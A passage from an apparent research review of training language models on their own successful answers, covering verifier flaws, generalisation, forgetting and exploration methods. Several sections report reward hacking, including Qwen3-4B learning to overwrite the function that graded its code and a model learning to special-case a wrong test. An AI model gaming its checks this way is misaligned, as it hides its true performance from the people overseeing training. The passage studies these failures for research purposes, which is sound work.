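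The assumption that the policy makes many attempts at each question matters most when questions are hard. If 1 percent of attempts contain sound reasoning and the policy makes eight attempts, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one answer passes and every passing answer is a guess. If 10 percent contain sound reasoning, the chance is 39 percent. Averaging over many questions helps only if what the network learns from one question carries over to the others.

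Repeating a question can also make the assumption that α exceeds β false. If the right option is B, every attempt that ends in B passes, however the policy chose it. After one exact round, all attempts end in B, so β has risen from 0.25 to 1. The share of attempts with sound reasoning therefore stays at 31 percent in every later round. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which is plausible when questions are varied and the model cannot memorise their answers.

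The theorem also treats all unsound reasoning as one group. Suppose 20 percent of attempts reason soundly, 20 percent recall the answer and invent the working, and 60 percent guess among four options. The first two kinds always pass and guesses pass a quarter of the time, so unsound attempts as a whole pass 44 percent of the time. The theorem's assumption therefore holds and sound reasoning becomes more common, but recall grows at the same rate. If guesses keep passing only a quarter of the time, repeated rounds of training remove them and leave half the attempts sound and half recalled. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when biases from earlier training happen to produce right answers.

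Their experiments support an improvement on some test sets but not all. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model approved the reasoning. On the competition problem sets AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 1,024. The untrained model had caught up under the ordinary pass@k, which checks only the answer. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

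Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training. After 180 steps, most pass rates on easy questions were close to 100 percent, but a substantial share of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning, as the theorem's weak points would suggest. However, the average share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training.

By contrast, Ding and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent as accuracy improved. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the difference. They also averaged differently. Wen and colleagues calculated the share with sound reasoning separately for each question. A share pooled over all correct answers can stay constant even if reasoning improves on every question, because newly solved hard questions add more flawed answers.

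### Checking the steps

The direct remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Beyond Correctness* describes PROF, which ranks correct answers using a model that scores each step, and discards the lower-ranked half. In the sample with 26.3 percent flawed answers, this removed 65.9 percent of the flawed ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from discarding half at random. The flawed share of the remaining answers falls to about 18 percent, but PROF also discards about 44 percent of the sound answers.

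Strict filtering leaves little to train on in hard tasks, where sound answers are scarce. Ding and colleagues' FAPO therefore keeps the flawed answers but subtracts a fixed penalty from their scores. A sound correct answer scores +1, a flawed correct answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, and training compares each score with the group's average. As the model improves and sound answers come to outnumber wrong ones, training switches from reinforcing flawed answers to discouraging them. With two sound answers, one flawed and five wrong, the average is −0.375, so the flawed answer is above average and is reinforced. With five sound, one flawed and two wrong, the average is +0.375, so the flawed answer is below average and is discouraged.

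This scheme needs a fast judge that detects real errors. Ding and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to find the first faulty step in an answer, penalising it more the further its prediction was from the true step. The penalty makes it harder for the model to earn full reward by guessing that an answer is flawed. FAPO lowered the share of flawed answers during training and scored higher than the ordinary method on three benchmarks at nearly every checkpoint.

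Mang and colleagues instead trained with a model that scores the whole solution against a marking guide written for each problem. On AIME 2024, the trained model produced at least one solution with sound reasoning in 1,024 tries for 62.6 percent of problems, compared with 26.7 percent after training on outcomes alone. Miracle steps fell by 71 percent. Among problems that the model answered correctly at least once, about a quarter still had no sound solution, down from just over half.

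A step checker is still a verifier, and a policy can learn to satisfy it without reasoning well.

### How a rare exploit spreads

An exploit is a way to pass the verifier without doing the task, such as writing a program that returns the expected test outputs. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in one attempt in 1,000, the exploit always passes, and the policy's other attempts on new problems pass 20 percent of the time. Each exact round then multiplies the odds of using the exploit by 1/0.2 = 5.

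| Exact rounds completed | Attempts using the exploit | Pass rate according to the verifier | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 38.5% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 1.2% |

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) explains that a model needs only repeated reward feedback to learn an exploit. Training on failures as well would not prevent this, because the verifier labels the exploit a success. The measured pass rate rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only that number would think training was going very well.

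An exploit spreads more slowly when honest attempts usually succeed. If they pass 80 percent of the time, the odds that an attempt uses the exploit grow by a factor of 1.25 per round, and the exploit takes 31 rounds to reach half of all attempts instead of five. Exploits are therefore most dangerous on hard tasks. If the policy never samples the exploit, training cannot reinforce it directly.

In *Steering RL Training*, the language model Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that evaluated its code. When trained with GRPO, it discovered this loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and it eventually tried to overwrite the function in nearly every answer, even when its code was correct.

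Other attempts to produce exploits have been less successful. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned very slowly to use the exploits unless prompted to look for them. In fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models carried their use of exploits over to new coding problems much more readily.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison between training with MBPP's original tests, which some wrong programs pass, and training with stricter tests for the same programming problems. After 400 steps, the model trained with the stricter tests was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Wrong programs that passed the original tests did not become more common during training.

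The kind of error probably explains much of this difference. Overwriting the evaluation function works on every problem, so successes on all of them reinforce the same behaviour. A gap in one problem's tests leads to reward for a particular wrong program, which is of little use to the model on other problems.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately added errors to a verifier and found that the damage from rewarding an irrelevant behaviour depends mainly on how common the behaviour is at the start and how well it fits the true goal. The average error rate before training can be a poor guide to this damage. In one test, the verifier accepted numerical answers within a range around the correct value. Halving the range and placing it entirely on one side of that value reduced the initial number of false positives but led to worse results, probably because every error then pushed the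 model in the same direction.

### Training on honest answers only

Even a filter that removes every exploit may leave traces of exploiting in the data. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using coding problems whose prompts included test cases, one of them incorrect. A program could pass all the tests only by special-casing the incorrect one, which they counted as a hack.

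Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required a special exception, and it hacked 28 percent of the time. They selected honest answers from ten per problem, removed any hacks that a language model judge detected, and searched the rest by hand for more. This left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. It hacked nearly as much as a model trained entirely on hacks with the instruction left in. As a commenter noted, this comparison overstates the effect, because the second model could learn that it should hack only when told to. Hacking decreased when the researchers trained on the honest examples with the instruction left in.

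They attribute the increase to the reasoning before each program. Half of the training examples included a mention of the test cases, 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified the incorrect test case. In some, the model wrote about making a special exception but decided against it. With the instruction removed, the model learned to reason about passing tests without being asked to, which sometimes led to a hack.

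Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text does not express it. This tends to happen only when both models share an origin, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test the proposed cause more directly, but the post doesn't report doing this.

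The experiment covers one small coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and ariana_azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result also depends on changing the prompt between sampling and training, which the plain loop does not do. STaR does change the prompt, because it removes its answer hints before training. By the same reasoning, a model trained that way might learn to write working that justifies an answer it has already chosen.

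### Goals that fit only the training tasks

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the verifier is right about every attempt. Suppose a robot has to fetch a tool, and in training the tool is always in the left-hand drawer. "Open the drawer that holds the tool" and "open the left-hand drawer" then succeed equally often. Success conditioning multiplies the probability of both rules by the same factor, so it never favours the intended one. When the tool is in another drawer, a robot following the second rule goes to the wrong place, although it can still open drawers. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In the hacking experiment, by contrast, the training and test problems were of the same kind.

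If only a few training tasks are exceptions, the robot learns the intended rule slowly. When the tool is elsewhere in 1 percent of tasks and the robot applies one rule throughout, each exact round multiplies the odds of the intended rule by 1/0.99. At that rate, it takes about 219 rounds for even odds to become nine to one. With exceptions in 10 percent of tasks, it takes about 21. Penalising failures has the same average effect as imitating successes when the attempts are fresh, so varying the training tasks more is a better remedy than treating failures differently.

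### Rewarding a refusal to answer

A gate that admits only correct answers never reinforces "I don't know". On the four-option question, a guess passes a quarter of the time and a refusal never does, so one exact round removes every refusal. Refusals survive only if the gate admits some of them. If it admits half of them at random, refusing becomes more common relative to guessing, because 0.5 is more than 0.25, but less common relative to any method that is right more than half the time. The admission rate therefore sets the probability of being correct above which training favours answering over refusing.

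In *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024) built a method called Auto-CEI around this trade-off. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers, adding an admission of uncertainty to the wrong ones. They then ran expert iteration with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value in between for a refusal. A refusal scored higher if the model had reasoned for more steps before refusing, which discourages it from immediately refusing easy questions.

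Auto-CEI resamples answers in favour of high rewards and then deletes the wrong ones, so it still learns by imitating the answers that remain. Once training settles, it changes the number of steps at which a refusal starts to earn a positive reward, then repeats the process. It seeks the best balance between accuracy on the questions the model answers (weighted 0.8) and the share of questions it answers (weighted 0.2).

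Zhao and colleagues compared it with expert iteration on correct answers alone, using logic puzzles (BoardgameQA), mathematics (MATH) and planning problems about stacking blocks (Blocksworld). The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Task | Correct-only: right | Correct-only: wrong | Auto-CEI: right | Auto-CEI: wrong | Auto-CEI: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 67.8 | 32.2 | 59.7 | 10.9 | 29.4 |
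| MATH | 42.0 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 36.1 |
| Blocksworld | 71.0 | 29.0 | 74.8 | 6.9 | 18.3 |

Auto-CEI cut wrong answers by half or more on every task. It also reduced right answers on two of the three tasks, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes declines to answer when its answer would be correct. Much of the fall in wrong answers comes from teaching the model to refuse, by whatever method. Even ordinary expert iteration followed by refusal training cut wrong answers to 13.8, 23.4 and 4.4 percent. Auto-CEI gave between 2 and 7 percentage points more right answers than this simpler method.

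The method measures difficulty by the number of reasoning steps, which suits long problems better than short ones. It also doesn't check the steps. In the first stage, the model imitates the faulty reasoning before each admission of uncertainty, so it can learn to doubt an answer without learning where the reasoning went wrong.

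## Does the improvement carry over to new problems?

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for performance on several kinds of test. A model trained on two-digit sums such as 47 + 38 might be tested on new two-digit sums, sums with more digits than any in training, a different task such as writing a program, or a task it could already do, such as translating a sentence. A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, as with the robot that learned to open the left-hand drawer wherever the tool was.

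The evidence is thinnest on harder problems, where Chaudhry's test was inconclusive.

### Imitating oneself and imitating a teacher

Supervised fine-tuning trains a policy to imitate a fixed set of answers, which can come from the policy itself or from a teacher. The policy's own correct answers are ones it already gives with some probability, while a teacher's may be ones it would almost never give.

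Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, express this difference as a KL divergence. Let π be the policy, p its success rate and π₊ the success-conditioned policy. Let q be any distribution over answers that all pass the verifier. Every passing answer y satisfies π(y) = p × π₊(y), so

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π₊) + log(1/p).

The term log(1/p) is the same for every q, and KL(q‖π₊) is zero only if q equals π₊. The distribution of the policy's own successes is therefore closer to the policy than any other distribution that contains only correct answers.

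The toy policy used earlier adds the columns correctly in 30 percent of attempts, rounds correctly in 15 percent and makes an error in the rest. The divergence from this policy is log(1/0.45), or 0.80, for its own successes, 1.90 for a teacher who always rounds correctly, and 6.91 for a teacher who always uses a correct method that the policy tries once in 1,000 attempts.

A policy has to change its behaviour more to learn from answers that are very different from its own. Because tasks share the network's parameters, that change can disrupt abilities unrelated to the new task. But a policy trained only on answers close to its own can miss methods that a teacher could show it and that it would never find by itself.

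### Self-generated and human solutions

*Beyond Human Data* compared self-generated solutions with human ones in 2023, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Its method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks. It kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the model on them, starting again from the original model in each round.

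The larger model, PaLM 2-L, solved 41.0 percent of new MATH problems after two rounds and 41.9 percent after three. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3 percent, so fresh samples from a better model helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one. Further rounds on MATH also raised accuracy on GSM8K, which was not in the training data.

In programming, by contrast, most of the gain came in the first round, and more rounds lowered accuracy both on new APPS problems and on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the likely cause is overfitting to a small set of problems.

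Models trained on their own solutions clearly outperformed models trained on human ones, partly because they had several solutions per problem. To remove that advantage, the researchers took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once and trained on one solution to each, either human or self-generated. The self-generated solutions still gave better results. The suggested reason is that they are closer to what the model would write anyway, which fits the calculation above.

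Factors other than closeness also matter. The smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training questions.

The trained models also kept their other abilities. They showed no major loss on any task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and the model trained on MATH did better than the original when it reasoned step by step. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which the researchers marked by hand, PaLM 2-L trained on MATH beat every other model compared except GPT-4. That ranking is weak evidence about the training itself, since the other models differed in many ways.

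Restarting from the original model each round seems to have helped. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, accuracy on APPS was similar but accuracy on HumanEval was much lower.

ReST-EM also raised PaLM 2-L's pass@k at every k tested, whereas success-only training lowered pass@k at large k in Zhu and colleagues' runs. The cap of ten solutions per problem, the restarts and the small number of rounds would all limit narrowing, but the experiments don't separate their effects. The gains were largest on questions the original model had solved 25 to 75 percent of the time.

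### Does supervised training only memorise?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made a much-quoted case against supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then changed each task's rules or appearance.

One task is a card game in which the model must combine four card values to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task is to follow directions through a city. In training, the model described its turns with compass directions such as "north", but in the test it used "left" and "right". Separate tests changed the colour of the cards or switched from New York to other cities.

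All models began with some supervised training. Chu and colleagues then continued with either more supervised training or PPO. In the tests with changed rules, they used the same amount of computation for both methods.

| Changed test | Starting model (%) | After PPO (%) | After more supervised training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
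| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The navigation figures for new directions are for single steps, and completing a whole route is much harder. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so 77.8 percent is 14 routes. Even so, on every changed test, PPO improved the model and supervised training made it worse.

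This does not show that success-only training leads models to memorise, because the supervised models imitated expert responses, with one ideal answer to each prompt, rather than their own successes. The models trained with PPO learned from their own fresh attempts, received different penalties for different errors in the card game, and could revise an answer after a message from the verifier. Any of these advantages could explain part of the gap.

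Chu and colleagues tried less perfect training data for the card game, with earlier errors and verifier messages included in the prompts. Performance on the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that supervised training itself was the cause, not the data. That conclusion is too broad, because ruling out the data would require training the model on its own correct answers, and they do not report such a run.

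PPO also depended on the supervised stage. Without it, every PPO run on the card game failed, because the untrained model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. When the supervised stage went so far that the model got under 1 percent of steps right with the new directions, PPO could not restore its accuracy.

### The effect of examples that are too hard

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the difficulty of the training examples rather than on penalties. GRPO learns only from prompts of medium difficulty, because it ignores those whose answers are all right or all wrong. Ordinary supervised training uses every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

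Lu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. One task was to name the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The model first gave eight answers for each training image. An image counted as easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained a separate model on each group, using the correct labels and the same number of images each time.

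The tests on unfamiliar images used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that image classifiers mislabel. The table gives the change in accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.96 | +2.05 | +1.03 |
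| Medium | +7.26 | +1.35 | +1.36 |
| Hard | +7.08 | −14.07 | −6.20 |

Training on hard images improved the model's accuracy on new photographs of the same kind as much as training on medium-difficulty ones did, but it greatly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar images. In a second task, finding a described object in a picture, the effect on unfamiliar images was much weaker. Training on hard examples changed the same model's accuracy on the two unfamiliar test sets by +0.43 and −0.97 points.

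Lu and colleagues then compared complete training methods. The next table gives average accuracy over the four unfamiliar test sets from both tasks.

| Training | 3-billion model (%) | 7-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Supervised, medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Supervised, easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 62.1 |

The best method leaves out only the hard examples. So medium examples are not especially helpful here, and the main problem with ordinary supervised training is that it includes hard ones. Making just 5 percent of the training images hard lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.74 points compared with a set that had none. Hard examples also produced much larger gradients, as expected from the log loss.

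Success-only training leaves these examples out automatically. In object naming, a successful answer is one word that matches the label, so supervised training on easy and medium images is almost the same as one round of success-only training with one success kept per image. This supervised training beat GRPO on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A at both model sizes. On ImageNet-R, the smaller model scored 61.7 percent, compared with 57.7 percent under GRPO, and the larger model scored 55.9 percent, compared with 51.4 percent.

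This is good evidence that a policy can improve on unfamiliar inputs without penalties for failures. But naming an object doesn't allow for different solution methods, and success-only training is most likely to do worse on tasks that do. GRPO was also unstable in these runs. The larger model's score on ImageNet-R dropped sharply between steps 300 and 400, so GRPO's result depends on when training stops. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

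### Direct comparisons on other tasks

Very few experiments from 2026 use unfamiliar tasks to compare a model trained only on its own successes with one trained on the full reward. Lu and colleagues ran one such experiment on reasoning. They trained the same two models on MMK12, a set of school problems with images, and tested them on five other collections, four in mathematics and one of general knowledge. They compared success-only training and GRPO with supervised training on verified solutions by a much larger model, GLM-4.5. The figures below are averages over the five test collections.

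| Training | 3-billion model (%) | 7-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own successes only | 48.7 | 54.2 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Teacher's solutions | 49.8 | 54.8 |
| Teacher's solutions, medium problems | 51.5 | 56.2 |

Success-only training finished 0.6 points behind GRPO on the smaller model and 0.3 ahead on the larger, differences that could easily be chance. The comparison omits the starting models' scores, so we can't tell how much either method improved them. Training on the teacher's solutions did slightly better than both, so a strong enough teacher can outweigh the benefit of staying close to the policy, at least on related problems.

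In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine how the amount of data affects whether improvement carries over to new problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics, such as science questions and action planning. The average score rose from 33.8 to 43.8. They then trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate correct solutions written by either the GRPO-trained model or the stronger Qwen3-14B.

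With one correct solution per problem, imitation matched GRPO on mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. Imitating solutions from the GRPO-trained model transferred better than imitating those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 30 percent from Qwen3-14B transferred better still. But GRPO had used eight attempts per problem. When Hou and colleagues gave imitation about 39,000 correct attempts, as many as GRPO had used, most of the gap between the two methods disappeared.

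Hou and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers and imitating those too. This is hard to explain if the benefit comes from filtering out failures or penalising them. They suggest that the wrong attempts still contain useful correct steps. They also found that larger datasets cover more of the rare solution methods, and that the trained models use these methods to solve more of the unfamiliar questions. If rare methods do help in this way, a policy trained only on successes may transfer less well as it narrows to one method, even while its score on the training task rises.

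The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence here. First, the correct solutions came from a GRPO-trained model or a stronger one, never from the original model, so the experiment shows how well imitation can transfer once another method has found the answers. Second, some scores seem to measure answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2 percent, the GRPO-trained model 45.7 and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1. Random guessing would give around 10 percent, so the last model must often have answered in a form the scoring program could not read.

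### What the model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues studied whether training on a new task damages old abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, either with GRPO or by imitation. For mathematics and chemistry, the answers to imitate came from stronger models. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the trained models on six unrelated tests of knowledge, language and programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, GRPO left the old abilities almost unchanged, while imitation reduced them substantially.

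To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem on which they could train a network to completion. The network sees a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so for a 6 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to recognise clothes, and they measured how much of that ability it lost while training on digits. In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, regardless of which correct answer the network was most likely to give.

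On the digit task, forgetting depended closely on how far the trained network had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence. A single curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across training methods, and a similar curve accounted for 71 percent in the language models.

They then calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible change. These labels follow the original network's success-conditioned policy. Supervised training on labels drawn from this policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so imitating the original network's successes was the best method tested in this small problem.

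A further experiment compares four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effect of using the policy's own current answers from the effect of penalising wrong ones. "1–0 REINFORCE" is success-only training with fresh attempts. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and here both answers came from other models.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
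|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current policy | Yes | Less |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The current policy | No | Less |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | More |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | More |

The results depended heavily on the source of the answers and little on penalties. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to argue against a paper from the same year by Lai and colleagues, who also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but attributed it to learning from negative examples.

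The test favours Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, but it covers only one task and one fairly small model. It also leaves out the most common form of success-only training, which makes many passes over a fixed batch of the model's own earlier successes. Such a batch starts close to the model's policy, but a network that memorises it can still end up far from that policy. The fall in HumanEval accuracy after extra rounds of ReST-EM on APPS may be an example of this.

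### Robots that practise

For a robot, generalising can mean learning movements that nobody demonstrated, and Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* that practice can make this possible. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model of images and text, then trained it on human demonstrations to imitate the actions and to predict how many steps remained until the goal.

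An attempt then counted as a success and ended when this predicted number of remaining steps fell below a small threshold, so one person could supervise several robots as they practised. On LanguageTable, a set of tasks in which a robot follows written instructions, spending 10 percent more robot time on practice raised the success rate from 45 to 75 percent. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 percent.

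However, the robots also learned from failed attempts, including the good steps within them. Each action earned a reward equal to the fall in the predicted number of remaining steps. For example, a movement that cut the prediction from 20 to 17 would earn 3, and dropping a peg would earn −25 if it raised the prediction from 5 to 30. The results therefore support practice with detailed feedback, but they cannot show that training only on successes would have been enough.

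Training with the step-by-step reward can also remove useless steps, which imitating successes alone tends to preserve. In a small simulation, the demonstrations always passed through five unnecessary points on the way to the goal. Imitation copied the detour, while practice with the step-by-step reward soon produced nearly direct routes.

*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024) is closer to success-only training. Its system, SOAR, lets a robot practise, uses a vision-language model to judge which attempts succeeded, and retrains the robot only on those. The robot learns to reach goals shown as images, which are taken from the states it reached during the successful attempts. Each success therefore provides examples of reaching many intermediate states, which gives the policy more to learn from than the single instruction it was following. The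 researchers also tried training the robot to imitate the successful attempts as responses to the written instructions, and found this much less efficient.

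## Which changes to the recipe keep exploration alive?

Researchers have proposed changes to every step of the training loop, from sampling to labelling, to counter the loss of exploration. Most either give hard tasks more weight or stop common solution methods from displacing rare ones, but not both. Several add failed attempts back into training.

### More attempts where success is rare

With adaptive sampling, the learner attempts each task until it has a set number of successes, as Davis and Recht suggested for optimising log p. Suppose a policy solves an easy task in 90 percent of its attempts and a hard one in 5 percent. With 100 attempts at each, it gets about 90 successes on the easy task and 5 on the hard one, and it has a 44 percent chance of getting fewer than five on the hard one. If it instead stops after five successes on each task, it needs an average of 5.6 attempts on the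 easy task and 100 on the hard one, for a total of about 106 instead of 200.

The number of attempts needed rises quickly as tasks get harder. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, five successes take 5,000 attempts on average. Any practical version needs a limit on attempts, and the hardest tasks will still reach that limit with few successes or none.

Another way to look for new successes is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. Zelikman and colleagues tried this in place of hints, with temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7, and consistently got worse models than with the plain loop. More of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and in arithmetic, the working that the model learned to write became meaningless. Generating ten answers also took about ten times as long as generating one.

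### A hint after a failure

STaR's hints require only one extra attempt per failed question. In principle, they could replace a lot of sampling, because a model that conditioned perfectly on the right answer would sample from the success-conditioned policy on its first try. A real model may instead write reasoning that merely justifies the answer it was given.

The benefit of hints varied between tasks. On addition, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1 percent to 32 percent, and the model learned several lengths at once. Without hints, it generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, hints raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent and the share of training questions with usable working from 69.7 to 86.7 percent.

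Hints made little difference on the GSM8K word problems, where accuracy was 10.7 percent with them and 10.1 percent without. They added usable working for only 0.5 percent of the training questions, so GPT-J could seldom write a solution that reached the correct answer, even when given that answer.

Hints work only when the answer is known and there is a sensible way to put it in the prompt. The model also needs some initial ability. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop started on addition with GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

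### A separate explorer

A bonus for unusual answers moves a policy further from its usual answers than a hint does, but it can damage abilities that the reward doesn't test. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, therefore give the bonus to a separate copy of the model. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), trains this copy as an explorer, which won't be deployed, and trains a student on the explorer's successful answers.

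1. Train the explorer with DAPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier. A correct answer earns +1 plus a novelty bonus, and a wrong answer earns −1.
2. Keep the explorer's answers that are correct, finish within a token limit and contain no repetitive loops. Of these, keep the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Fine-tune the student on those answers.
4. Train the student with DAPO, without the novelty bonus.

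The next round's explorer and student both start from this student and work on new problems. A round can also use several explorers in parallel and pool their answers.

The novelty bonus comes from two small networks that take the language model's internal activations as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output. The second network predicts poorly for kinds of answer it has rarely seen, so its prediction error measures novelty. Punjwani and Goldblum give the bonus only for correct answers, because training became unstable when the explorer was also rewarded for novel but incorrect ones.

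The ExpDis experiments used three small models and mathematics problems. Each method had 300 reinforcement learning updates, with 64 answers per update. ExpDis used 200 of its updates to train the explorers and 100 to train the student. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@64 |
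|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 | 29.6 | 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times the updates | 47.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 82.8 | 30.9 | 62.4 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 | 34.8 | 72.6 |

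With several rounds, ExpDis raised pass@64 by 6 to 12 points over DAPO, and even one round beat DAPO with four times as many updates. On the smallest model, plain GRPO averaged 43.9 on pass@1, five points below one round of ExpDis. The student also used a wider range of approaches. A classifier that grouped its answers by method found about 50 percent more groups than under DAPO.

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made answers more varied in wording but slightly less accurate. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following to modestly below the untrained model's. The ExpDis student avoided this drop in scores.

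There are two reasons to be careful with these gains. More than half of the one-round improvement over DAPO on the smallest model comes from a single competition set, AIME 2026. The student's DAPO stage also used a fifth of the DAPO baseline's learning rate. The lower rate might preserve variety by itself, and the ablations don't isolate its effect.

The ablations test whether imitation is enough. On AIME 2024, the smallest model scored 50.1 after DAPO and 49.8 after imitating the filtered answers without the final DAPO stage. It also scored 49.8 when it imitated unfiltered answers and then trained with DAPO. The complete method scored 52.8. Imitation alone nearly matched DAPO, but the imitated answers came from an explorer that had learned from failures. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so the complete method's 2.7-point lead over DAPO amounts to less than one problem.

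Two other novelty measures also beat DAPO on average, with pass@1 of 47.4 and 48.1, so the gain doesn't depend on the random network. The size of the bonus matters more than the choice of measure. At four times the usual weight, the explorer gave nearly twice as many different final answers, but the student gave fewer than the untrained model did. Adding rounds and explorers helped up to about four rounds with three explorers, then results began to worsen. Each explorer had very few updates by then, so a larger budget might support more of both.

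### Choosing which successes to keep

Capping the number of successes per task can also balance the data after sampling. With a cap of five, the 90 and 5 successes from the two tasks above become 5 and 5, so the easy task's share of the examples falls from 95 percent to half. Capping has almost the same effect as MaxRL's weighting, which averages within each task, and it reduces training time.

However, a random cap can speed up the loss of rare methods. Suppose 80 of the 90 easy successes add the columns and 10 use rounding. Five successes drawn at random will include no rounding 55 percent of the time. By the earlier calculation for drift, the chance that two successes use different methods halves in about 3 rounds if five successes are kept, compared with 62 rounds if all 90 are. Averaging within the task keeps all 90 and avoids this faster loss, but requires more training.

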